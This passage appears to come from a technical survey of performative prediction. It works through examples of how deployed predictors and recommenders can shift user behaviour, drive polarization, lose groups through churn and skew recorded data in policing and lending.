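Miller and colleagues show that the general threshold can't be raised. Their example has β = γ = 1 and loss −θz + ½θ², and the data point z always equals εθ, so the performative risk is (½ − ε)θ². The only stable point is θ = 0 (unless ε = 1), but when ε > ½, that point has the highest performative risk of any model. The gap between its risk and the optimum's grows with the permitted range of θ.

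The loss in this example is half the squared error without the term ½z². On fixed data, this term is the same for every model, so omitting it doesn't change which model fits best. After deployment, the model affects the data, so omitting the term can change which model has the lowest risk. At ε = 0.6, the risk without the term is −0.1θ², which is lowest at the most extreme models allowed. With the term, the risk is 0.08θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.

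Staying below the threshold guarantees convexity for a wide class of problems, but particular problems can be convex far beyond it. For location and scale families, Miller and colleagues prove a stronger theorem that also uses the curvature of the loss in the outcome. For half the squared error and outcomes centered on εθ, it gives a curvature of 1 − 2ε + ε² = (1 − ε)², which is never negative. The same bound applies to the viewing-time example, and the theorem also covers the exponential one, so all of these risks are convex regardless of how strong the influence is.

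### Extending the conditions

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the general threshold to cases where only part of the data responds to the model. If a fraction α of the data is unaffected, the curvature of the performative risk is at least γ − 2(1 − α)εβ. When three-quarters of the data is unaffected, the remaining quarter can be four times as sensitive before the guarantee fails as when all the data responds.

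Cyffers and colleagues restrict the direction of the influence instead of its strength. They consider classifiers that sort people into a favored and an unfavored class, as in college admissions or lending, where people in the unfavored class change their features in response. They prove that, for shifts that are linear in the model's parameters, the performative risk is convex if deploying more accurate models makes classification harder. In one dimension, suppose a person's score is θx and deployment adds kθ to x for people in the unfavored class, which adds kθ² to their scores. If k is positive, this moves them closer to the favored class, and the added term is convex, so the risk stays convex however large k is. The theorem does not cover cases where more accurate models make people easier to classify.

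All these results assume that the data respond smoothly to the model. But according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), jumps are common in practice, because many decisions depend on whether a prediction is above or below a cutoff. Perdomo gives the example of school counselors who pay extra attention to students whose predicted probability is below a fixed cutoff. No finite ε describes such a jump, so the convexity theorem doesn't apply.

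Steering a forecast across a jump in the outcome's probability can also lower the loss a lot, even if the slope at the stable point is zero. Suppose a student has a 65 percent chance of graduating, and the school gives extra help to anyone with a forecast below 60 percent, which raises the chance to 90 percent. An honest forecast of 65 percent has an expected squared loss of about 0.23. Moving it slightly doesn't affect the student's chance, so the slope of the uncertainty is zero. A forecast just below 60 percent triggers the help and is then about 30 points too low, but its expected loss is about 0.18 because the student is now much more likely to graduate.

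### Why an optimum may still be undesirable

The false forecast in this example helps the student. In the exponential example, the forecasts are correct, but minimizing the loss leads to a score of zero for everyone. The performative risk in that example is convex, so a company could easily find its minimum, but convexity has no bearing on whether anyone would want the outcomes there.

Miller and colleagues make a similar point about lending. A bank may want few people to default, as well as accurate forecasts of who will. They suggest adding a penalty to the loss for outcomes far from a target. For location and scale families that satisfy the conditions of their stronger theorem, the risk stays convex under any convex penalty that depends only on the outcome. Such a penalty doesn't change the stable points of repeated retraining, because on fixed data it is the same for every model. It affects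 only methods that account for the model's effect on the data.

The form of the penalty matters too. Take the exponential example with x = 1 for everyone, and suppose the company wants an average outcome of 10. It adds a penalty of w(y − 10)² for each outcome y. The performative risk becomes

½θ² + w[(θ − 10)² + θ²],

and the optimum is θ = 20w/(1 + 4w). With w = ½, the average outcome is about 3.3. Increasing w raises it, but never above 5, because the penalty applies to each person's outcome and therefore also punishes spread, which grows with the average. If the company instead penalized the squared gap between the average outcome and 10, a large enough w would bring the average as close to 10 as it wanted.

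## When does it favor people becoming alike, and when drifting apart?

Suppose a news site has two equal-sized groups of visitors. Visitors in one group click on a certain kind of story with probability 0.6, and visitors in the other with probability 0.4. A group-aware model, which has each visitor's group as a feature, forecasts 0.6 or 0.4 and has an expected squared loss of 0.24. A pooled model, which lacks that feature, forecasts 0.5 for everyone and has an expected squared loss of 0.25.

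The table shows what happens to these losses if the site changes its visitors and each model then makes the best forecast it can.

| Click probabilities | Group-aware model | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (before) | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The group-aware model lowers its loss as much by driving the groups apart as by moving both to 0.9, but the pooled model does so only by moving both to 0.9.

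### Differences that count as noise

The law of total variance explains the table. It splits the variance of an outcome y into the average variance within the groups and the variance between the groups' averages:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | group)] + Var(E[y | group]).

The group-aware model's loss is the first term, the variance within groups. The pooled model's loss is the sum of both terms, because it doesn't separate differences between groups from chance. Before the change, the sum is 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25. Driving the groups apart makes it 0.09 + 0.16. This moves variance from within the groups to between them, so the group-aware model's loss falls to 0.09 while the pooled model's stays at 0.25. Moving both groups to 0.9 makes the sum 0.09 + 0, which lowers both models' losses to 0.09.

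The last row of the table shows that becoming alike doesn't help if people converge on an even chance of clicking. For clicks, the pooled loss is m(1 − m), so it depends only on the overall click rate m. Polarization can therefore lower the pooled loss if the groups differ in size. If the first group makes up 80 percent of visitors, driving the groups to click rates of 0.9 and 0.1 raises the overall rate from 56 to 74 percent and lowers the pooled loss from about 0.25 to 0.19.

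For viewing time, suppose the groups watch 8 and 12 minutes a day on average, each with a fixed standard deviation of 3 minutes. The group-aware loss is 9, and the pooled loss is 9 + 4 = 13. If both groups move to 10 minutes, the pooled loss falls to 9. If they move to 5 and 15 minutes, it rises to 34. The group-aware loss is 9 in every case, so people becoming alike lowers only the pooled loss.

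Most real models have some useful features and lack others. Such a model's prediction loss falls when people with the same features become more alike, even if people with different features drift apart. Better features therefore remove one reason to make the whole population uniform, but the model can still lower its loss by making each group more predictable.

### Tastes that follow recommendations

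Whether a site could move people in these ways depends on how their tastes respond to what they see. Researchers have proposed several models of this response. None of the algorithms in the models below minimizes performative risk, because none accounts for how its choices will affect its later loss. So the models can show that a drift would make people easier to predict, but not that an algorithm would cause the drift for that reason.

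Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's tastes and each item as arrows of length 1, with a dimension for each attribute, such as a film genre. The person's affinity for an item is the inner product p·q of the two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After the person consumes item q at time t, her tastes become

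p̃ = p + η(p·q)q,

rescaled to length 1, where η is the size of the step. She moves toward items she likes and away from items she dislikes, a pattern called biased assimilation.

Suppose η is 0.5 and a person has an affinity of 0.5 for an item. If the system recommends it repeatedly, her affinity rises to 0.65, then 0.79, and reaches 0.97 after five rounds. For someone who starts at −0.5, affinity falls toward −1 at the same speed.

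Dean and Morgenstern first study algorithms that maximize reward, meaning the person's affinity for each recommended item. This is almost trivial, because the system can pick any item for which she has some positive affinity and repeat it until she loves it. In the example, the total shortfall from a perfect score of 1 per round never exceeds about 1.3, regardless of the number of rounds. If her preferences are unknown, the system can test one item for a while and switch to an opposing item if her ratings are negative. Its expected shortfall then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

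Whether this drift lowers prediction loss depends on how affinity affects the data. If a rating equals affinity plus noise of a fixed size, a model that tracks her tastes has the same loss before and after the drift. If she instead clicks with probability (1 + affinity)/2, the squared loss drops from 0.19 to zero when affinity rises from 0.5 to 1 or falls from −0.5 to −1.

### Growing alike and apart at once

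In earlier work with the same update rule, Hązła and colleagues showed everyone the same content, and the population split toward two opposite poles. Dean and Morgenstern find that when a system personalizes recommendations by giving each person the available item closest to their tastes, tastes gather around the items instead. They call this mode collapse.

Suppose people's tastes point in directions between 0° and 90° in two dimensions, and the only items are at 20° and 70°. People at 0° and 44° both end up at 20°, so their tastes become identical. People at 44° and 46°, whose tastes were nearly identical, end up 50° apart. Any measure of whether people have become more alike therefore depends on which pairs it compares.

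Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, find a similar mixture in a model that adds confirmation bias and social ties. A user with affinity s for an item responds positively with probability

(1 + s)^β / [(1 + s)^β + (1 − s)^β],

where β is the strength of confirmation bias. At s = 0.2, this probability is 60 percent if β = 1 and 88 percent if β = 5. A positive response moves the user's interests toward the item, and a negative one moves them away.

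Tang and colleagues ran the model using the ratings of 7,375 users in the Ciao dataset. Over time, users generally grew more similar to their closest matches, but the distances between pairs of users became more varied. Tang and colleagues interpret this wider variation as global polarization. Recommendations also covered fewer categories and matched users' interests more often.

The system in this model doesn't minimize a loss. Tang and colleagues report rising "accuracy", by which they mean the share of recommended items with an affinity above 0.7. The drift would usually lower prediction loss too. With β = 1, raising affinity from 0.2 to 0.7 raises the chance of a positive response from 60 to 85 percent and cuts the squared loss from 0.24 to 0.13. With β = 0, responses are coin flips, so no drift can make them easier to predict.

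Tang and colleagues call homogenization inevitable, but they prove it only for pairs of users who already lean strongly the same way on some category, in a system that ignores social ties. They measure similarity by an inner product, which grows when the users' interest vectors get longer, even if the angle between them stays the same.

### Friends, books and biased readers

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, study biased assimilation among people who influence one another. They base it on experiments by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who found that people given the same inconclusive evidence came away with more extreme opinions. Let x be a person's opinion, between 0 and 1, and s the average opinion of her friends. If she gives her old opinion no separate weight, her new opinion is

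x^b s / [x^b s + (1 − x)^b (1 − s)],

where b is her bias. Suppose her opinion is 0.7 and her friends average 0.5. With b = 0 she adopts their average. With b = 0.5 she moves to 0.60, with b = 1 she stays at 0.70, and with b = 2 she moves to 0.84.

If nobody is biased, this process never increases disagreement between friends, even if people strongly prefer friends like themselves. Dandekar and colleagues also consider two equal groups that start on opposite sides of 0.5. If people are four times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, the groups reach consensus when the bias b is below 0.4, keep disagreeing when b is between 0.4 and 1, and go to opposite extremes when b is 1 or higher.

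This part of the model has no recommender. But suppose a site wants to predict clicks, and each person clicks on a story favoring one side with a probability equal to her opinion. Polarization would cut a group-aware model's loss to zero, while consensus would raise it to 0.25 because the groups meet at 0.5. A pooled model's loss would be 0.25 throughout.

Dandekar and colleagues also analyze three simple algorithms that recommend red or blue books. Take a reader whose books are 60 percent red, in a very large catalog:

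- **SimplePPR** takes many random walks from the reader to one of her books, to another owner of that book, and to one of that owner's books. It recommends the book where most walks end, which for this reader is red.
- **SimpleICF** picks one of her books at random and recommends the book that shares the most owners with it. That book has the same color, so 60 percent of recommendations are red.
- **SimpleSALSA** takes one three-step walk and recommends the book where it ends. The share of red recommendations is between 50 and 60 percent.

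An unbiased reader is equally likely to accept a red book or a blue one. Of the three algorithms, only SimplePPR polarizes her, because it turns a small majority into a uniform list. All three polarize a biased reader, who accepts a red book with 60 percent probability and a blue one with 40 percent. With SimpleICF, for example, 69 percent of the books she accepts are red.

These algorithms follow fixed rules and don't minimize a loss or maximize a reward. If the biased reader ends up with only red books, she accepts every red recommendation and rejects every blue one, so the loss from predicting her acceptances falls from 0.24 to zero. If the unbiased reader drifts to one color in the same way, the color of her next book becomes easy to predict, but her acceptances remain as uncertain as before.

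### Learning from a person who keeps moving

The recommender in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), by Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, is trained to predict users' reactions. It gives each item a score s and predicts that the user will like it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It recommends higher-scoring items more often. After each round, it adjusts its profile of the user slightly to lower the log loss on the current reactions.

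Kalimeris and colleagues assume that users are always somewhat more extreme than the forecast. For a fairly sensitive user (0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1), an item with a score of 1 has a forecast of 73 percent but a true probability of 85 percent. The system responds by raising the score, and the true probability rises too, staying above the forecast. At a score of 3, the two are almost equal, at about 95 percent. The log loss on that item falls from 0.47 to 0.19 as the score rises from 1 to 3.

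They prove that, if the items are varied enough, the expected adjustment is zero only at a profile that gives every item a score of zero. From any other starting point, each expected step makes the profile vector longer, which generally means more extreme scores. The system therefore moves away from its only equilibrium, where the user is equally likely to react either way to any item. Each step is ordinary learning on current data and isn't taken to make the user more predictable, but the user does become more predictable, which lowers the loss.

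*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also studies a model that minimizes its loss on current data. Polarization here means that one group crowds the others out of the population. In the paper's example, 70 percent of people have an outcome of 1 and the rest have an outcome of 0, and the model must give everyone the same forecast. The best forecast is 0.7, which has a loss of 0.09 for the majority and 0.49 for the minority. The group with the higher loss shrinks, so the majority's share rises to 74 percent and the average loss falls from 0.21 to 0.19. Eventually only the majority is left and the loss is zero, although nobody's outcome has changed. The loss comes entirely from differences between the groups, so a model that could give each group its own forecast would have had no loss to begin with.

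### Does a more accurate model speed up the drift?

Lowering prediction loss can affect whether people become alike or drift apart if the system uses its forecasts to choose what they see. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues simulate a user who sees five of 100 items at a time. Her chance of clicking on an item rises with her interest in it. Clicking shifts that interest by a small amount, and ignoring the item shifts it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

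An algorithm given a user's exact interests, which showed her the five highest-ranked items, pushed her interests to extremes faster than two algorithms that learned from clicks. Random recommendations also caused drift, but much more slowly. Adding a little random error to the first algorithm sped up the drift because it uncovered items the user responded to more strongly. Larger errors slowed it down again.

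These algorithms select items to get clicks or at random, and none minimizes prediction loss. The drift would still lower that loss, because a click becomes almost certain as interest grows. Jiang and colleagues also tested an algorithm that shows the items in which the user's interest is changing fastest, regardless of how strong that interest is. The user came to love some of these items and reject others. This mix of outcomes is closer to what a system graded on prediction would favor, because rejection is as predictable as enthusiasm.

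### Changing the psychology

Most of these results depend on people reinforcing the tastes they already have. To see how much this matters, we can return to the two groups with click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and suppose the site repeatedly shows everyone the same topic. The table gives the eventual squared losses under different assumptions about how people respond.

| Effect of repeated exposure | Final click probabilities | Group-aware model | Pooled model |
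|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes don't change | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Everyone likes the topic more | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Those who like it like it more, the rest like it less | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Interest settles at an even chance | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Everyone gets bored and stops clicking | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

People become alike when what they see only attracts them, and drift apart when it can also repel them. Repulsion matters less under personalization, because a system that shows people only what they like rarely triggers it. People then likely form clusters, as in Dean and Morgenstern's mode collapse.

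Boredom works against reinforcement. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations, but they leave this out of their model. Jiang and colleagues include it as a special case of a linear rule, in which interest μ becomes (1 + k)μ + b after each exposure. If k is positive, interest generally grows or falls without limit. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. With k = −0.5 and b = 0, it settles at zero, which means an even chance of a click under the formula in their simulation. With b = −1.5, it settles at −3, where the chance is about 5 percent and the squared loss is only 0.05. So boredom keeps interest within bounds, but people may still become very predictable.

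Jiang and colleagues say that interest goes to extremes under very mild conditions, but their weaker definition only requires interest to stray arbitrarily far from its starting point now and then. A noisy process that keeps pulling interest back toward an even chance can meet this definition by letting interest stray far on extremely rare occasions, while the prediction loss stays near 0.25 almost all the time. Their simulation includes items like this, because about half of the steps are negative, which means a click lowers interest.

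Kalimeris and colleagues' amplification result also depends on the direction of the drift. If users were always slightly less extreme than the forecast, then under the same equations, with small enough steps, the profile would shrink toward zero and reactions would become harder to predict. Facebook, where some of the research took place, limits the finding to "certain user behaviors" in its summary of the work (Facebook, 2021).

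Recommendations can change what people consume even if their tastes are fixed. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), users choose among recommended items according to stable preferences, and only a few are strongly drawn to extreme topics. Most users pass over the extreme items, so a system that learns from their choices may recommend those items less, without anyone's tastes becoming easier to predict.

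The assumed psychology also affects which remedies work. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) examines users who are drawn toward what they see. If a company adds a penalty for harmful content to its objective but ignores this attraction when choosing recommendations, the penalty may not change the best policy.

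## Can the loss fall because hard-to-predict people leave or go unobserved?

Suppose a service forecasts the behavior of 100 users. Its average loss is 0.1 for 80 users and 0.4 for the other 20, who are harder to predict. The average over everyone is 0.16. If 10 of the hard-to-predict users leave, the average falls to 12/90, or about 0.133, even though the model's forecasts and the remaining users' behavior haven't changed.

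In general, if ℓ is a user's loss and s is the chance that she stays, the average loss among those who stay is

E[ℓ] + Cov(s, ℓ)/E[s].

The covariance between loss and the chance of staying is negative when people with high losses are more likely to leave. Here it is −0.024, and dividing by the average chance of staying, 0.9, shows that the average loss falls by about 0.027. If easy-to-predict users left instead, the average loss would rise. The company can check for this by weighting its remaining users to match the original 80–20 mix, which brings the average loss back to 0.16. The check fails if no hard-to-predict users remain, or if the ones who left were unlike the ones who stayed.

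Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site whose users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The researchers built the users' response to the top article into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence that real audiences behave this way.

### Why a group can keep shrinking

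A company that retrains its model on whoever is still there can lose a group gradually without trying to. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, assume that people are more likely to quit a service when its predictions for them are bad. The expected number of users in group k is then

λₖ(next round) = λₖ(this round) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ,

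where Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. If ν(R) = 1 − R and 1,000 people join each round, a group with a loss of 0.2 levels off at 5,000 users and a group with a loss of 0.5 at 2,000.

A group's loss also depends on its size, because a model that minimizes average loss weights each group by its share of the data. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, the outcome is always −1 in one group and always 1 in the other, and the model must give everyone the same forecast. When the groups are the same size, the best forecast is 0, which gives everyone a squared loss of 1.

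Suppose a fraction e^(−loss) of each group's users stays each round, and one of two groups grows by chance to 55 percent of the total. The best forecast moves toward that group, so its loss falls to 0.81 while the other group's rises to 1.21. About 44 percent of the larger group then stays, but only 30 percent of the smaller one. If equal numbers of newcomers join both groups, a small imbalance grows by about 10 percent per round. As in Jin and colleagues' example, the average loss falls toward zero as the larger group's share grows, but the smaller group's loss rises from 1 toward 4.

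If people were quicker to quit, and only e^(−2 × loss) of them stayed, a small imbalance would shrink by about a third each round, because most users would be newcomers, who join both groups equally. With absolute instead of squared loss, the best forecast switches to the larger group's outcome as soon as that group is ahead at all, and Hashimoto and colleagues find that no retention function makes the balance stable.

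They also simulated a classifier that started out about equally accurate for two equally large groups. Small random differences in accuracy set off the same process, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from one group was left. The retraining was never designed to drive anyone away, since each round treated the current set of users as fixed. Minimizing performative risk would create an incentive to drive people away, because the resulting fall in average loss would count as an improvement.

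*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version. If a group's retention rises whenever its share of the population rises, then under mild starting conditions a group whose share begins to shrink keeps shrinking. Common fairness rules, such as accepting the same proportion of each group, don't necessarily prevent this. Equalizing whatever makes people leave does help, but the company has to know what that is. It might be the error rate for a speech recognizer and the rejection rate for a lender.

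### Giving more weight to high losses

Hashimoto and colleagues propose a different remedy for companies that don't know which group each user belongs to. The model minimizes the worst average loss that could result from reweighting the data within certain limits, rather than the ordinary average. In practice, this means choosing a threshold, ignoring every loss below it, and squaring the amount by which the other losses exceed it. With a threshold of 0.2, only the 20 hard-to-predict users in the opening example would count.

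In the simulation with the classifier, this kept accuracy at about 80 percent. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on text autocomplete. They trained simple language models on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, in different proportions, and had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers retype tweets in one of the two dialects with autocomplete from the models. They collected 1,000 responses on workers' satisfaction and whether the workers would keep using the system, then simulated how the user base would change over time. For African-American English, the new objective raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70 to 85 percent. Both fell slightly for Standard American English.

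No real users left a service during this study. The workers' comments suggest that they cared more about whether the system could complete slang than common words. The training loss doesn't reflect this preference, so it is an imperfect guide to who would leave.

A group's high loss may also be mostly irreducible uncertainty, which giving the group more weight can't reduce. Hashimoto and colleagues add that an adversary could create high-loss data that look like a minority group, and they advise against using the method for decisions about loans or criminal justice.

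### Leaving for a better service

People who leave one service may find another that predicts them better. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies groups that move toward whichever service has the lowest loss for them, while each service retrains on its current users. The paper proves that the total loss over all users of all services never rises. In the stable outcomes, each group generally uses only one service.

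Suppose the groups with outcomes of −1 and 1 now have two services to choose from. If each group splits evenly between them, both services forecast 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. After a slight disturbance, each service ends up with one group and predicts it perfectly. Each service's own loss falls from 1 to 0, as it would if one group had stopped using such services altogether. The company running a service can't tell from its remaining users whether the people who left are now better or worse off.

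Sorting can also settle on a bad arrangement. Suppose the outcome is 0 for 45 percent of people, 1 for another 45 percent, and 5 for the remaining 10 percent. The total loss is lowest, at 0.225, when one service forecasts 0.5 for the two large groups and the other forecasts 5. But if the people at 1 and 5 share a service, it forecasts about 1.7, the other forecasts 0, and nobody gains by switching. The total loss is then about 1.3, most of which falls on the smallest group. In Dean and colleagues' simulations, adding more services reduced the total loss but increased it for some groups.

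### What a short test would miss

People take time to leave, so a company may not see a composition effect when it tests a new model. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) gives an example using recommendation quality, such as a click rate, instead of prediction loss. An established algorithm has a quality of 75 percent for one segment of users and 25 percent for another, for an average of 62.5 percent. A new algorithm lowers quality to about 70 percent for the first segment and raises it to about 44 percent for the second. In a short test on existing users, the average rises to 63.7 percent.

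The company adopts the new algorithm. More users in the low-quality segment now stay, and more in the high-quality segment leave. The average eventually falls to 61.1 percent, below where it started, and the user base shrinks by about 3.5 percent. All of the fall after the test comes from the change in who uses the service. A short test of a model that drives away hard-to-predict people could similarly miss most of the model's effect on the average loss.

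Ma's model is theoretical, but platforms can test how recommendations affect departures. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a four-week randomized experiment on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform. It compared recommendations designed to retain users against ones designed to maximize matches, with about 3,000 recruiters in each condition. The experiment addresses one link in Hashimoto and colleagues' loop. Testing the whole loop would require repeatedly retraining models on the remaining users and tracking each group's loss. The evidence described here for the whole loop comes from theory and simulation.

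### Crimes that nobody records

The measured loss can also fall when everyone stays but the model affects which outcomes get recorded. Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. The patrols record the crimes they come across, and the software uses these records in its next forecast.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains one ball for each crime recorded in either of two neighborhoods. Each day, the police draw a ball, put it back, and send an officer to that ball's neighborhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball for that neighborhood.

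If an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one neighborhood and an 11 percent chance in another, the share of patrols sent to the second neighborhood eventually approaches 100 percent. If the chances are equal, the patrols settle at a random split, and every split is equally likely when the urn model starts with one ball for each neighborhood. The records can't correct the split because a neighborhood with 90 percent of the patrols also produces about 90 percent of the records.

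Ensign and colleagues ran the model with estimates of drug crime in two Oakland neighborhoods. Based on those estimates, 56.7 percent of patrols should have gone to the neighborhood with more crime, but the simulated share rose to 100 percent. Suppose the city scores the software on how well it predicts which neighborhood the next recorded crime will come from. If patrols matched the true crime rates, about 63 percent of recorded crimes would come from the higher-crime neighborhood, and a correct forecast would have a squared loss of 0.23. Once all patrols go there, every recorded crime comes from there and the loss is zero, even though the other neighborhood still has 43 percent of the crime.

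Residents' crime reports don't depend on where the patrols are, so they weaken the loop. If the police give these reports the same weight as their own discoveries, the busier neighborhood's share is about 60 percent under Ensign and colleagues' formula, still above 56.7 percent. This calculation assumes that reports reflect true crime rates, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is generous.

Real crime patterns also change over time. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used crime data from Baltimore, found that bias grew in most scenarios but not constantly, because patrols could be redirected when crime locations changed. PredPol, a commercial system, was generally fairer and more accurate on average than the alternatives in the study, but its bias usually grew faster.

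### Loans that nobody made

Banks have no repayment data on the applicants they reject, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that the problem also arises in bail decisions, because a court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

Suppose half of a bank's applicants have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the other half have a 60 percent chance, and the bank's forecasts are exactly right. If it lends to everyone, the average squared loss is about 0.14. If it stops lending to anyone with a forecast below 80 percent, the measured loss falls to about 0.05, even though the applicants and the forecasts are the same as before.

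Retraining on accepted applicants can make the forecasts for everyone else worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, construct a case where everyone would repay. A feature x is 1 for 10 percent of applicants and −1 for the rest. The model gives each applicant a score of θx and forecasts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). Because the two groups get opposite scores, the model can't forecast that everyone will repay. The bank lends only to applicants with a score of at least zero.

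Say θ starts at 1 and can't exceed 3. The bank lends only to people with x = 1, all of whom repay, so retraining raises θ to 3. The log loss on borrowers falls from 0.31 to 0.05, and the model has become better at predicting them. But it also lowers everyone else's predicted chance of repaying from 27 percent to 5 percent, and the loss over all applicants rises from 1.21 to 2.75. With complete data, the best θ would have been 0, which gives a loss of 0.69 for every applicant.

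### What sampling outside the model's choices would reveal

Even unlimited data on accepted applicants wouldn't show how accurate the model is for all applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that the average loss can't be determined without further assumptions. In the example with the 80 percent cutoff, the squared loss on the rejected applicants would be 0.16 if they all repaid and 0.36 if none did. The loss over all applicants could therefore be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.20.

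A bank can try to infer the missing outcomes from similar applicants it accepted, but *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) finds that this has only modest potential to improve credit scoring. Correcting the evaluation for the missing cases was much more promising. Valdrighi and colleagues train the model using a pessimistic estimate of the loss on rejected applicants, which assumes that their chance of repaying falls within a certain range. In their lending simulation, this did almost as well as training on every applicant's outcome.

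Random sampling needs fewer assumptions. Suppose a model gives each of 500 loan applicants a 60 percent chance of repaying. The bank would normally reject them all, but it lends to 25 chosen at random. If 23 repay, the forecasts were probably much too low. In an estimate for all applicants, each of these 25 borrowers would count as 20 applicants. The estimate would be noisy, and the bank would lose money if many of the 25 borrowers defaulted.

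Ensign and colleagues use similar weighting to correct the police records. Suppose two neighborhoods have equal crime rates, but one gets 90 percent of the patrols and the other gets 10 percent. Officers might record nine crimes in the first and one in the second. Dividing each count by the neighborhood's share of patrols gives 10 for both. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding a larger share of the records from neighborhoods that get more patrols. In their simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct split. The correction can't help with a neighborhood that never gets patrols, because there are no records to reweight.

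Users who have left are harder to learn about, since a company can't simply decide to observe them. It could pay a random sample of them to come back for a while, although people who return for money may not behave as they did before.

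## Which ways of training a predictor find these solutions?

Training won't necessarily produce a model that makes people easier to predict, even if doing so could lower its loss. A model would also score better if it had memorized the test answers, but developers keep the test data out of training, so training doesn't push the model to memorize them.

Krueger and colleagues use this example to distinguish the incentives that exist from the ones that training responds to. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve performance. It is revealed if the training method would make a learner adopt the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if not. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for example because it has too little data.

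Whether an incentive is hidden depends on the training method as well as the loss. A company could therefore start steering its users by switching training methods, even if it kept the same loss. Hiding the incentive doesn't prevent accidental steering, because a model can change its users even when training doesn't reward it for doing so.

### Repeated retraining

The usual response to changing data is to retrain. The company deploys a model, collects the resulting data, finds the model that fits those data best, deploys that one, and so on. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization:

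θₜ₊₁ = the model θ with the lowest expected loss on data from D(θₜ).

They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε, γ and β are the sensitivity, curvature and slope limit from the convexity theorem, except that β must now also cover changes in the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the first biased coin example, where ε was 0.2, the forecasts were 70, 74 and 74.8 percent, so the distance to the stable forecast of 75 percent shrank by a factor of five each round.

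Above the threshold, retraining may never settle. If the average outcome is 1.5 times the forecast, a company that starts with a forecast of 1 will move to 1.5, then 2.25, and keep increasing it. Retraining can also fail to settle when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, with a squared loss of 1 every time, while a constant forecast of ½ would have a loss of 0.25.

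The theorem requires the loss to curve upward in the model's parameters, which usually isn't true for neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) requires this curvature only in the model's predictions, a condition that squared loss meets, but it sets a stricter limit on how much the data can change when the predictions change. Under these conditions, retraining converges to a stable model, or at least close to one.

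Each round of retraining compares models on the same data, so a model's score does not depend on the data it would produce. These results therefore do not mean that retraining selects for predictable outcomes. Retraining happened to make the event more certain in the coin example with ε = 0.2, but it made the event less certain in the self-negating example with ε = −0.25, moving its probability from 60 to 58 percent.

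In Miller and colleagues' example with the loss −θz + ½θ², retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. The data point z is always εθ, so the best fit to the current data is ε times the current model. If ε is 0.6 and the company starts at θ = 1, retraining gives 0.6, then 0.36, and approaches zero. The performative risk is −0.1θ², so it rises from −0.1 to −0.036 to about −0.013, and is highest at zero. If the missing ½z² were restored to the loss, zero would be the best model instead of the worst, but retraining would produce the same sequence of models.

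### Comparing models after deployment

An A/B test can find a forecast that lowers loss by making outcomes easier to predict, even when retraining misses it. In the coin example with ε = 0.25, suppose a company considers replacing its stable forecast of 63.3 percent with one of 70 percent. On data collected under the stable forecast, the new one has a higher loss, 0.2367 compared with 0.2322. But if the company gives each forecast to a random half of its users, the new one has a loss of only 0.2300, because it makes the event more certain for the users who receive it. The company would then adopt the new forecast, perhaps without anyone realizing why it did better.

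This gain is small, but a large platform could detect it. With about 43,000 users in each group, the expected difference would be twice its standard error. The test has to last long enough for people to respond. If users in one group influence those in the other, the comparison will miss part of the effect.

Derivative-free search automates such comparisons step by step, but it can get stuck when the performative risk isn't convex. Miller and colleagues note that it generally takes a lot of data. The number of samples needed to get within Δ of the lowest risk grows roughly with d²/Δ², where d is the number of model parameters.

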